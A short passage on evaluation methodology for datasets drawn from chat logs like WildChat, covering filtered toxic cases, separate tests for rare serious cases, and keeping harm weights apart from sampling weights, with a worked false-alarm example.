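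One released version of WildChat leaves out conversations flagged as toxic. This protects readers, but samples drawn from it may miss some of the most serious cases entirely. When a log contains no such cases, researchers could take some from court records or accident reports. These should form a separate test, because the number collected this way doesn't show how often such cases occur.

Serious cases also deserve extra weight because mistakes about them do more harm. This weight should stay separate from the one that corrects for sampling. Suppose one model misses two of the five guests in danger and raises no false alarms, while another misses none but raises false alarms about 900 ordinary guests. The second model is better only if missing a guest in danger is more than 450 times as bad as a false alarm. People will disagree about how much worse it is, so a collection should publish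 the sampling weights and let its users choose how to weigh the harms.
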